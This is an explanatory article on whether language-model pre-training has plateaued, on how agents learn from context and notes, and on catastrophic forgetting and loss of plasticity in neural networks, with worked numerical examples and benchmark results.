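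Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 950. At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss for the file is 910. A newer model with the same total would appear to have a loss of 0.96 per token, because the program divides by 950. If the newer model's reported loss is also 0.91, its total is about 865, or 0.86 per token with the old tokenizer. The chart would then not show an improvement of 0.05, which is more than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

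The fall since GPT-5.2 would be unaffected as long as OpenAI kept the same tokenizer throughout. To avoid the problem in future, Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the file's size in bytes, a number that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a broader concern, that the curve's shape, flat and then steep, may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports this concern, calls it possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample makes each value less certain. But every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard passage raises all their losses, and chance alone poorly explains a fall as large as 0.15.

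A change in the training data is a more plausible source of distortion. Raschka cites choosing how much code to include in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pre-training. If OpenAI raised the share of code in 2026, its losses on code would fall faster than its losses on letters or medical notes. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures a model's fit to 546 separate domains, because a single held-out loss usually averages over many kinds of language. OpenAI's chart is narrower, covering only one company's code.

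### Losses over time and losses per unit of compute

OpenAI's chart plots each model's loss against the date on which the company released or evaluated the model. Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pre-training has not reached a plateau, but he would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That graph would show whether returns are diminishing, but OpenAI has not published it.

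If a company uses ten times as much computing power while better data and methods make each operation ten times as effective, the loss falls as much as it would after a hundredfold increase in computing power alone. Under the scaling law, that roughly halves the reducible loss. An observer who knew only about the extra computing power would credit the tenfold increase with the whole drop and greatly overestimate the returns to scale. Observers could make the opposite error about 2023 to 2025. If OpenAI used better methods to train smaller base models, the two changes could have cancelled out and left the loss flat, even though scaling and research both still worked.

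Even a graph against computing power would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows the floor for this dataset. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his metric. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the reducible loss. Assuming that a hundredfold increase in computing power halves the reducible loss, that fall is equivalent to an increase of about 80 times. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removed only a quarter, equivalent to an increase of six or seven times. Pachocki expects progress to appear slower as losses approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but the expectation also makes his view harder to test, because a flattening curve could mean either that pre-training was failing or that it was close to perfect prediction.

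Mint gives three further weaknesses from the post. Developers train on different mixtures of data and use different evaluation sets, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also does not capture advances made outside pre-training, especially chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. The flat stretch is therefore not evidence of a general slowdown in AI between 2023 and 2025.

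### How much of the improvement comes from data?

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates two of the causes that OpenAI's chart combines. To represent each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose an openly published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a program trained to recognise useful text.

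Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years. They could, for example, train a 2019 network on text from 2025, or the reverse. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, rather than by their losses on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different kinds of writing. They also repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise.

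At the largest budget tested, 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, so a model trained on the newest text needed about a twelfth of the computing power to match the score it would have reached with the oldest. Better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in the scores. If the gains multiply, together they are worth a 44-fold increase in computing power, not far short of one of the hundredfold steps.

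The experiment's small scale limits how far its results apply to frontier models. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took nearly 60,000 times as many operations as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han argue that small networks benefit unusually from clean text because they have little capacity to waste. A large network may do better with more text of lower average quality, especially since strict filtering would leave so little text that developers would have to repeat it dozens of times.

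They also think that their measure undervalues work on the models themselves. Many design improvements are meant to keep training from breaking down as networks grow, or to use memory efficiently across thousands of processors, rather than to save operations on a small run. They give the example of FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's central calculations. A test that stops at 10^19 operations captures little of the value of such work, although the largest runs might be impossible without it. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore a result about small models and easy tests, and it could be quite different at OpenAI's scale.

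Patel and Han reason that if better data has been the main source of efficiency, pre-training progress could stall once developers have filtered a fixed stock of text as well as they can, unless synthetic text keeps adding to it. They did not test synthetic text, but say they have no active reason to expect it to fail. They also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of this data work, because it consists largely of training a model on one selection of text, measuring the result and trying another.

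### Which claims of a plateau survive?

OpenAI's losses fell steeply in 2026, and neither the small sample nor the change of tokenizer readily explains the fall. Any claim in 2025 that base models could not get much better at predicting text was therefore wrong. Still, for almost three years OpenAI's main models gained little from pre-training and a great deal from what came after it. Because GPT-4.5 was an exception in the middle of that period, the pause looks more like a decision about where to use computing power than a limit OpenAI had reached.

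The available evidence does not settle whether the returns to computing power are falling. The scaling law predicts that each additional operation will improve a model less than the one before. OpenAI's figures do not contradict this, because they do not include the number of operations. They also do not refute Sutskever's argument about data, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much new human text its 2026 models used or how much of their training text was synthetic. Sutskever's prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything is also unresolved. The mathematical results look like a transformation in at least one field, but no one can say whether scale produced them without knowing how much larger the run was or what changed in post-training.

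Sutskever's complaint about generalisation also still partly holds. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship release of November 2026, has a far lower loss than models from a year earlier. Yet thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants, and that most of the feedback has been negative. In The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls it "quite misguided" to bet against the scaling of language models, but grants that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that require a lot of judgment. Sutskever compared current models to a student who has memorised every technique. That comparison now fits mathematics poorly, because an open problem has no published solution to memorise, but it still describes much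 of what users complain about in everyday work.

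## Can a model with fixed weights learn from its context and notes?

Patel made a similar complaint about everyday work in a June 2025 essay on the website of his show, the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but it didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, whereas all he could do for a model was rewrite its instructions.

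He compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens to the sound and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to a new student, who has to play a Charlie Parker tune straight away. Nobody will learn the saxophone from the notes, however much the teacher improves them.

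Patel granted that models do learn within a session. When he rejected a model's paragraph and pasted in his own version, its next suggestion was often good, but this grasp of his style disappeared when the session ended. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily and quickly as a person, and he expected AI companies to release a broken early version first. His later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that these companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if the companies were close to a system that learned like a person.

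### The replies to Patel

Nathan Lambert answered the June essay in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the present course of AI progress, because developers only need to keep scaling their systems and the result will be indistinguishable from the way people learn. He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, but as the start of a new type of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz made a weaker claim, which Transformer quotes, that models would still be transformational even if they never gained the ability.

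Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". According to Transformer, his colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The public evidence does not bear this out so far. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an October benchmark in which agents must pass each level to unlock the next, still describes continual learning as a key challenge for current agents. (An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor, that it uses over many steps.)

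Ryan Greenblatt shares Patel's rough date of 2032 but disputes his reasoning. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thought models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but that both are differences of degree. He also thought that a little extra training would fix models' performance on Patel's podcasting tasks, and that in most useful work something other than weak on-the-job learning holds models back.

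The saxophone example is most convincing for a beginner. A professional who joins a band can benefit from a note saying that the group plays the second chorus at half speed. In many fields, a pre-trained language model is closer to the professional than to the beginner, so how much it can learn from notes depends largely on whether what it still lacks can be put into words.

### How attention uses earlier text

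A language model uses the tokens in its input through a calculation called attention. In each layer, the network turns every token into a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. The key determines which later tokens will draw on this one, and the value holds the information they will receive. To process the current token, the network also calculates a query, q, and compares it with the key of every token so far:

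output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, d is the number of entries in a key, and aᵢ is the share of attention that token i receives. Suppose three tokens have match scores (q·k/√d) of 3, 1 and 0. Their shares are 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If the first token is from the line in a company glossary that defines the current term, the output consists mostly of information from that line.

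The computer running the model stores the keys and values so that it does not have to calculate them again for every new token. Meta has published the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which make it possible to work out how much space this takes. The model has 80 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each of these contains 128 numbers of two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token.

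*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a 300-page book is about 128,000 tokens. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights would need 42 gigabytes to store the book's keys and values. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the weights take up at two bytes each. Llama 3 can't accept an input that long, but several newer models can.

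The weights have far less room for each token of training text. Meta trained this model on roughly 200 tokens per weight, and each weight has 16 bits, so the weights can hold at most about 0.08 bits per training token. A token in the context gets 2.6 million bits, about 33 million times as much. Most of that space is redundant, because the network calculates the keys and values from text that needs only about four bytes per token. The comparison still helps explain why a model can repeat an invoice number from its context but usually not one it saw once in training. Pre-training has to compress the text, and the weights mainly keep information that recurs across many documents.

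The storage needed for context grows with every token, and the network has to compare each new query with all the stored keys. A model that kept all its past work in context would therefore become slower and more expensive to run every day.

### Retrieval, note files and summaries

Developers therefore keep most of the material outside the context as text. A million tokens take up only about four megabytes in this form, and the model recalculates the keys and values for whatever part is loaded. In retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, a search program finds relevant passages in a database and inserts them into the input. Chatbots summarise past conversations into a profile of the user, which they load at the start of the next conversation. Coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session and can open other files when a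 task requires them.

When a long task fills the context, the agent replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel found that after compaction, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Some developers now train models to manage their own context. In a method called Context-Folding, an agent starts a separate branch for a subtask and keeps only a short account of the result, which reduces the context in use to about a tenth.

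The LessWrong post compares a model with fixed weights to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. People with this condition can manage by using diaries and whiteboards, and an agent can use its files in the same way.

There has been evidence since 2023 that a model with fixed weights can learn from its own notes. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent with a frozen model that attempted tasks, such as growing a plant, in a text-based simulation called ScienceWorld and updated its notes after each trial. When it repeated the same task, it outscored Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reviewed its own mistakes, by 23 percentage points. Its notes also raised its first-attempt scores by 4 points in new surroundings and 13 points on new tasks, and updating them there added another 17 and 7 points, respectively. These gains were all measured in a small simulated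 world.

### Continual Learning Bench

An agent that scores well on a series of tasks may have learned from the early ones, or it may have been good from the start. To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran every system twice on the same problems. In one run it kept its memory from problem to problem, and in the other they reset it each time. The difference in reward is the gain, which they express as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

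normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (highest possible reward − reward without)

One of the six tasks asks 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.205 without memory and 0.551 with it, a gain of 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or 44 per cent.

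After question 20, the experimenters change the database. For example, they add a column with updated prices for electronics but leave the old column in place. An agent that relies on its notes will still use the old column and get outdated prices without an error message.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory system. These are eight of them, averaged over all six tasks:

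| Memory system | Model | What carries over between problems | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The whole history | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The history, summarised as it grows | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | Extracted notes, of which it retrieves ten per step | 20.2% | $18 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | The whole history | 20.1% | $18 |
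| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that the model keeps updating | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | A playbook, updated after each problem | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | Notes that the model keeps updating | 7.8% | $14 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The whole history | 6.2% | $15 |

The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, by keeping everything in its context. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms systems built to manage memory. It did outperform ACE, and it outperformed the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the notepad gained 9.4 per cent and plain context 6.2. Mem0 equalled plain context with GPT-5.4, though the margins of error on those two results are 6 and 9 points.

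The task sequences are also fairly short, between 12 and 120 problems. In a 2026 talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa said they may have been too short to expose the limits of plain context, which he does not present as the eventual solution. All the models tested are older than GPT-6, so newer ones may do better. None of the systems changed its weights.

### Keeping old lessons and accepting new ones

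A useful memory has to be stable, so that old lessons are still available when they apply, and plastic, so that new evidence can change them. Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into these two parts. The gain on the first problem after a change, such as the altered database, counted as stability, because the agent had only its earlier experience to go on. The gain on all later problems counted as plasticity.

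The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE, and plain context with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability, so their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Stability and adaptation seem to trade off, but the measure understates how much systems retain. Only two of the 40 database questions come at the very start or immediately after a change, so the stability share of that task would be small even with perfect recall.

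The series of tasks in such tests may also contain nothing worth remembering. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with controlled streams, in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it for a calendar. The paper compares controlled streams with naive streams, where nothing guarantees that earlier work will help. The tasks cover coding, online research and language reasoning.

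The naive streams barely distinguished one memory design from another, while the controlled streams showed more clearly which designs were plastic. On naive streams and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. For example, Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists a success rate of 64.4 per cent for ReAct, an agent that carries nothing over between tasks. Two agents with memory, ReMem and ExpRAG, scored about 59 per cent on the first of two measures, though ExpRAG scored 67.8 per cent on the second. MemProbe, Shu and colleagues' design, which filters out unreliable experiences before storing them, scored 66.7 per cent on both. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need a better balance between plasticity and stable reuse, but their results do not establish that a design must give up one to gain the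 other.

Frequent rewriting can also damage notes that started out useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares having a model extract written lessons from all of an agent's experience at once with having it update them as the experience arrives, which is how an agent at work would have to do it. Continuous updating scored 17 to 38 points lower, likely because each update starts from the previous summary, so a detail lost in one round can't return in the next. Patel found the same fault with compaction, and it may partly explain why keeping the whole history did so well in Continual Learning Bench.

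### What notes can and can't teach

The six tasks in Continual Learning Bench require different kinds of learning. The last two columns of the table come from the benchmark's published scores for all twelve systems.

| Task | What earlier problems reveal | Systems that gained from memory | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | Past sales figures and reusable code | 12 of 12 | 75% |
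| Database questions | Table layout and units | 12 of 12 | 44% |
| Radio monitoring | Which channels are in use | 12 of 12 | 38% |
| Bug fixing | Where things are in two code projects | 8 of 12 | 27% |
| Medical studies | How evidence from five studies fits together | 5 of 12 | 16% |
| Poker | How each opponent plays | 7 of 12 | 7% |

Memory worked best where an agent could write down a fact or save a program to reuse. In radio monitoring, for example, a transmitter may fall silent for long periods. An agent that has recorded the transmitter keeps reporting its channel as occupied, while an agent without memory reports only the signals in the current scan.

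Results were much worse where the lesson was a judgement about how to act. In poker, each opponent followed a fixed strategy with a weakness, such as calling every bet. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) over 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with its notepad. Its notes on the opponents apparently made it play worse. The medical task was harder in another way, because the agents received no score between studies and had to notice for themselves that their estimates conflicted. Even the system that improved most on this task made worse predictions than each study's average survival rate would have.

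Agents also had trouble revising their beliefs. One agent forecasting furniture sales decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its score fell slightly, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16 per cent a year, up to 580. A person who remembered both attempts would probably have chosen something in between. In the medical task, another agent had seen the variables that defined 28 groups of patients in earlier studies. When a new study left those variables out, the agent decided the definitions belonged to some other study and gave all 28 groups the same survival rates. Both agents had the information available, so better storage alone would not have helped.

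Whether models can learn the kind of skills and taste Patel had in mind from context and notes is still largely untested. A benchmark would have to simulate a user whose preferences the agent gradually discovers, and Asawa doubts that current models can simulate such a user well enough. According to the LessWrong post, learning these skills from context may be difficult because in-context learning probably recombines concepts the network already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. The post also describes an experiment in which models with at most 8 billion weights learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from their context. The models lost much of the first language once the second was introduced, so a model can forget what it has learned even when its weights don't change.

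*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) treats notes as only the fast half of a learning system. It proposes adding a slow half that gradually turns an agent's experience into lasting knowledge in the weights. It acknowledges that existing methods for this reduce catastrophic forgetting but don't eliminate it.

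## Why does new training erase old skills?

Turning an agent's experience into lasting knowledge in its weights runs into catastrophic forgetting, which *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* credits Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen with identifying and naming in 1989. A network spreads what it has learned about a task over many weights, and different tasks share some of them. Training on a new task changes the shared weights to lower the loss on that task, and the calculation doesn't measure the harm to the others.

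### A network with two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show this:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. If both weights start at zero, training brings them to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal and each weight gets the same adjustment. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 3. Its second input is zero, so w₂ doesn't affect the output and training leaves it at 1. Training raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network now answers task B correctly, but on task A it gives 4 instead of 2.

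The network could have learned both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on B alone can't reach these weights because it doesn't lower w₂. Replay can reach them by also training on A. In this table, the training program alternates between tasks and corrects the whole error each time.

| Example used | Weights afterwards | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 3) |
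|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| A | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |
| A | (2.75, −0.75) | 2 | 2.75 |
| B | (3, −0.75) | 2.25 | 3 |

Each round halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (3, −1). But replay requires keeping the old examples. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount of stored and replayed material grows with each one.

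### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves this problem with two complementary memory systems. The hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. According to the theory, the hippocampus replays recent memories so that the neocortex can learn them mixed in with older material, which protects the older knowledge.

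In the two-weight example, the hippocampus would be a list containing the entry "(1, 1) gives 2", and the neocortex would be the weights. One exposure is enough to add an entry to the list. The weights have to change slowly because each full correction for one task partly undoes the learning for the other, which is why w₁ swings back and forth in the table. Smaller corrections would reduce the swings but require many repetitions, which the list supplies.

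Kirkpatrick and colleagues took their idea from a different process in the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow, and they stay enlarged while it learns other things. If experimenters erase only these connections, the mouse loses the skill. This suggests that a brain also protects old skills by making the connections they depend on harder to change.

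### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues built an artificial version of this protection, called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, the training program minimises

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the loss on task B, wᵢ* is the value that weight i had after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the network's predictions on task A depend on weight i. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more to task A.

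In the two-weight network, both inputs of task A equal 1, so both weights matter equally and F is 1 for each. With half the squared error as the loss, training on task B minimises

½(w₁ − 3)² + (λ/2)[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

The best value of w₂ is still 1, because task B doesn't use w₂ and the penalty keeps it from changing. The best w₁ is (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the weights are (2, 1), so the network gives 3 on task A and 2 on task B, an error of 1 on each. With λ = 9 the errors are 0.2 on task A and 1.8 on task B. The two errors add up to 2 for every λ, so the method can only divide the error between the tasks, even though a solution with no error exists.

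The penalty misses the solution because it treats each weight separately. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, −1) raises w₁ by 2 and lowers w₂ by 2. The changes cancel on task A, but the penalty adds their squares, 4 + 4 = 8. The full Fisher information also has a term for each pair of weights, which here contributes −8 and brings the penalty to zero. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the usual shortcut, the diagonal approximation, as ignoring these interactions. Developers accept the shortcut because the full matrix for a network with a billion weights has about 10¹⁸ entries. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) estimated interactions only between weights in the same layer, and kept accuracy above 90 per cent over a sequence of 50 tasks.

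Even the diagonal version works much better than no protection. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed pattern for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier patterns. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it could learn many tasks in succession. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the reduction in forgetting and found that new tasks took slightly longer to learn.

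The results on ten Atari video games were more mixed. Each game was worth at most 1 point, awarded for human-level play, and the total never reached 1 without the penalty. One network trained with the penalty learned several games, but it didn't match ten networks trained separately. To find out why, the researchers added noise to weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information. This should have been harmless, but it hurt performance as much as adding noise to weights rated less important but still relevant. The penalty had therefore left some important weights unprotected.

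### Reinforcement learning and "RL's Razor"

Reinforcement learning appears to reduce forgetting without a penalty or any old examples. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from an outside source. They trained many copies of a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, varying the training settings, then tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while the old scores barely changed. Fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task only by losing some of the model's old abilities, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics. The same pattern appeared when they taught a simulated robot to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

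Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers, and on-policy training favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose that a question can be answered with "12" or "twelve", and that two copies of a model are trained until each is right 96 per cent of the time:

| | "12" | "twelve" | Wrong answers | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
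| After reinforcement learning | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| After imitating "twelve" | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.40 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p₀ ln(p₀/p)

Here p₀ is the original probability of an answer and p is the new one. Idealised reinforcement learning moves probability from the wrong answers to the right ones, keeping the right ones in their existing proportions. Imitation also has to reverse the model's preference for "12". This reversal doesn't improve accuracy, but it accounts for most of the divergence.

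Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71 per cent in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting less well. In the small network, even changes weighted by Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation penalises, explained only 58 per cent.

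In reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, the model trains on its own answers and learns from wrong ones as well as right ones. To separate these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot as little as with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on outside answers, both right and wrong, forgot about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. They also gave the small network labels calculated to minimize the divergence. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so what the model learned to output mattered more than the algorithm.

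### Later tests of the rule

Reinforcement learning has also been found to cause less forgetting in other models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reported this for Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights that learned arithmetic, general knowledge or instruction following. The paper attributed the effect to on-policy data, meaning answers the model writes as it trains. Fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written before training still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, probably because the model changes during training and those answers no longer match what it would write. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and was more efficient than generating them at every step.

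Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for diverging from the original model, but this penalty doesn't seem to be what prevents forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained models with and without it, and in most cases the trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar. In a simulation, they found that reinforcement learning lost its advantage over imitation, and forgot slightly more, when the model could produce only one cluster of outputs, because the whole cluster had to move to the new task. When old and new behaviour had separate clusters, which they consider more realistic, reinforcement learning left the old cluster nearly intact.

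Two theoretical papers examine supervised fine-tuning in simplified models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting, because a model also learns the style of the examples, which can shift its decisions on older questions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that if a tenth of the fine-tuning data comes from the old task, the ideal result of training assigns a tenth of the probability to the old behaviour. Without any old-task data, that share falls to zero.

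In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that reinforcement learning solves catastrophic forgetting. They argue that earlier tests were too easy. One used datasets published two to seven years before the model, so its pre-training data might have included similar material. They trained models that process images and text on five tasks from 2025, one after another, including navigation, medical images and financial charts. Reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. Adding a penalty for divergence on the current task did not prevent it and made new tasks harder to learn.

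The two-weight network shows how this can happen. The weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) give the same output on task B, so their divergence from the original on that task is identical, but only (3, 1) has forgotten task A. Luo and colleagues prove that forgetting is limited by the divergence on the old task:

change in average reward ≤ B × √(H × KL/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the average reward can fall by at most 0.07. But nobody can measure this divergence for all of a large language model's old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task instead because there are too many old tasks to test. Their measurement is a useful warning sign when the tasks are similar, but it can't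 prove that a model has kept its old skills.

### Does a larger model forget less?

Additional weights can reduce forgetting because a larger network has more ways to solve a new task without disturbing an old one. Suppose the example network has a third weight, starting at zero, whose input is 1 on task B and 0 on task A. Training on B now splits the adjustment between w₁ and w₃, changing the weights from (1, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1). The output on task A rises to 3 instead of 4, so the third weight halves the damage. Some damage remains because training still changes the shared weight w₁.

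Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that larger models and more pre-training data make forgetting less severe, but still call forgetting a persistent obstacle. Their main language experiments used a single model size, and they say the behaviour of frontier models remains unknown. Chen and colleagues found the advantage of reinforcement learning in both smaller and larger models, but the largest had only 8 billion weights.

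Comparisons of forgetting between large and small models also depend on how researchers measure it. If a large model's score on an old task falls from 80 to 70 and a small model's falls from 50 to 43, the large model has lost more points but a smaller share of its original score. The small model may also have had fewer skills to lose, and a benchmark can only detect losses in the skills it tests.

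### Loss of plasticity

A network can lose its ability to learn even if it forgets nothing. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks. In each task, it had to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower its score. The network reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

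A second experiment began with five image classes and added five more at a time until there were 100. The researchers kept training the network on the old classes, again to rule out forgetting, and compared it with one retrained from scratch at each stage. The earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes, and by the end the continuously trained network was 5 per cent less accurate than the retrained one.

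Simulated ant-like robots trained to walk with standard reinforcement learning fared worse. They adapted less and less well as the experimenters changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. Even with constant friction, performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, and by 20 million the robots failed every attempt. A learning agent's behaviour keeps changing the data it receives, so its training data can vary even in a fixed environment.

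Inside these networks, many units (the artificial neurons) had become dormant, meaning that they almost never responded to an input. Others had become nearly identical to one another. Dohare and colleagues counter this with continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least useful units. It rates each unit by a running average of

|output of the unit| × Σ |weights leading out of the unit|

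When the program replaces a unit, it gives the new one random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so the new unit doesn't immediately change the network's output. The program can't replace the new unit again for a set period. Replacements are rare. In the 100-class experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates, but these replacements eliminated the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

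In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested smaller ones in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). Their models had 5 to 314 million weights, excluding the table that represents the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh samples. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

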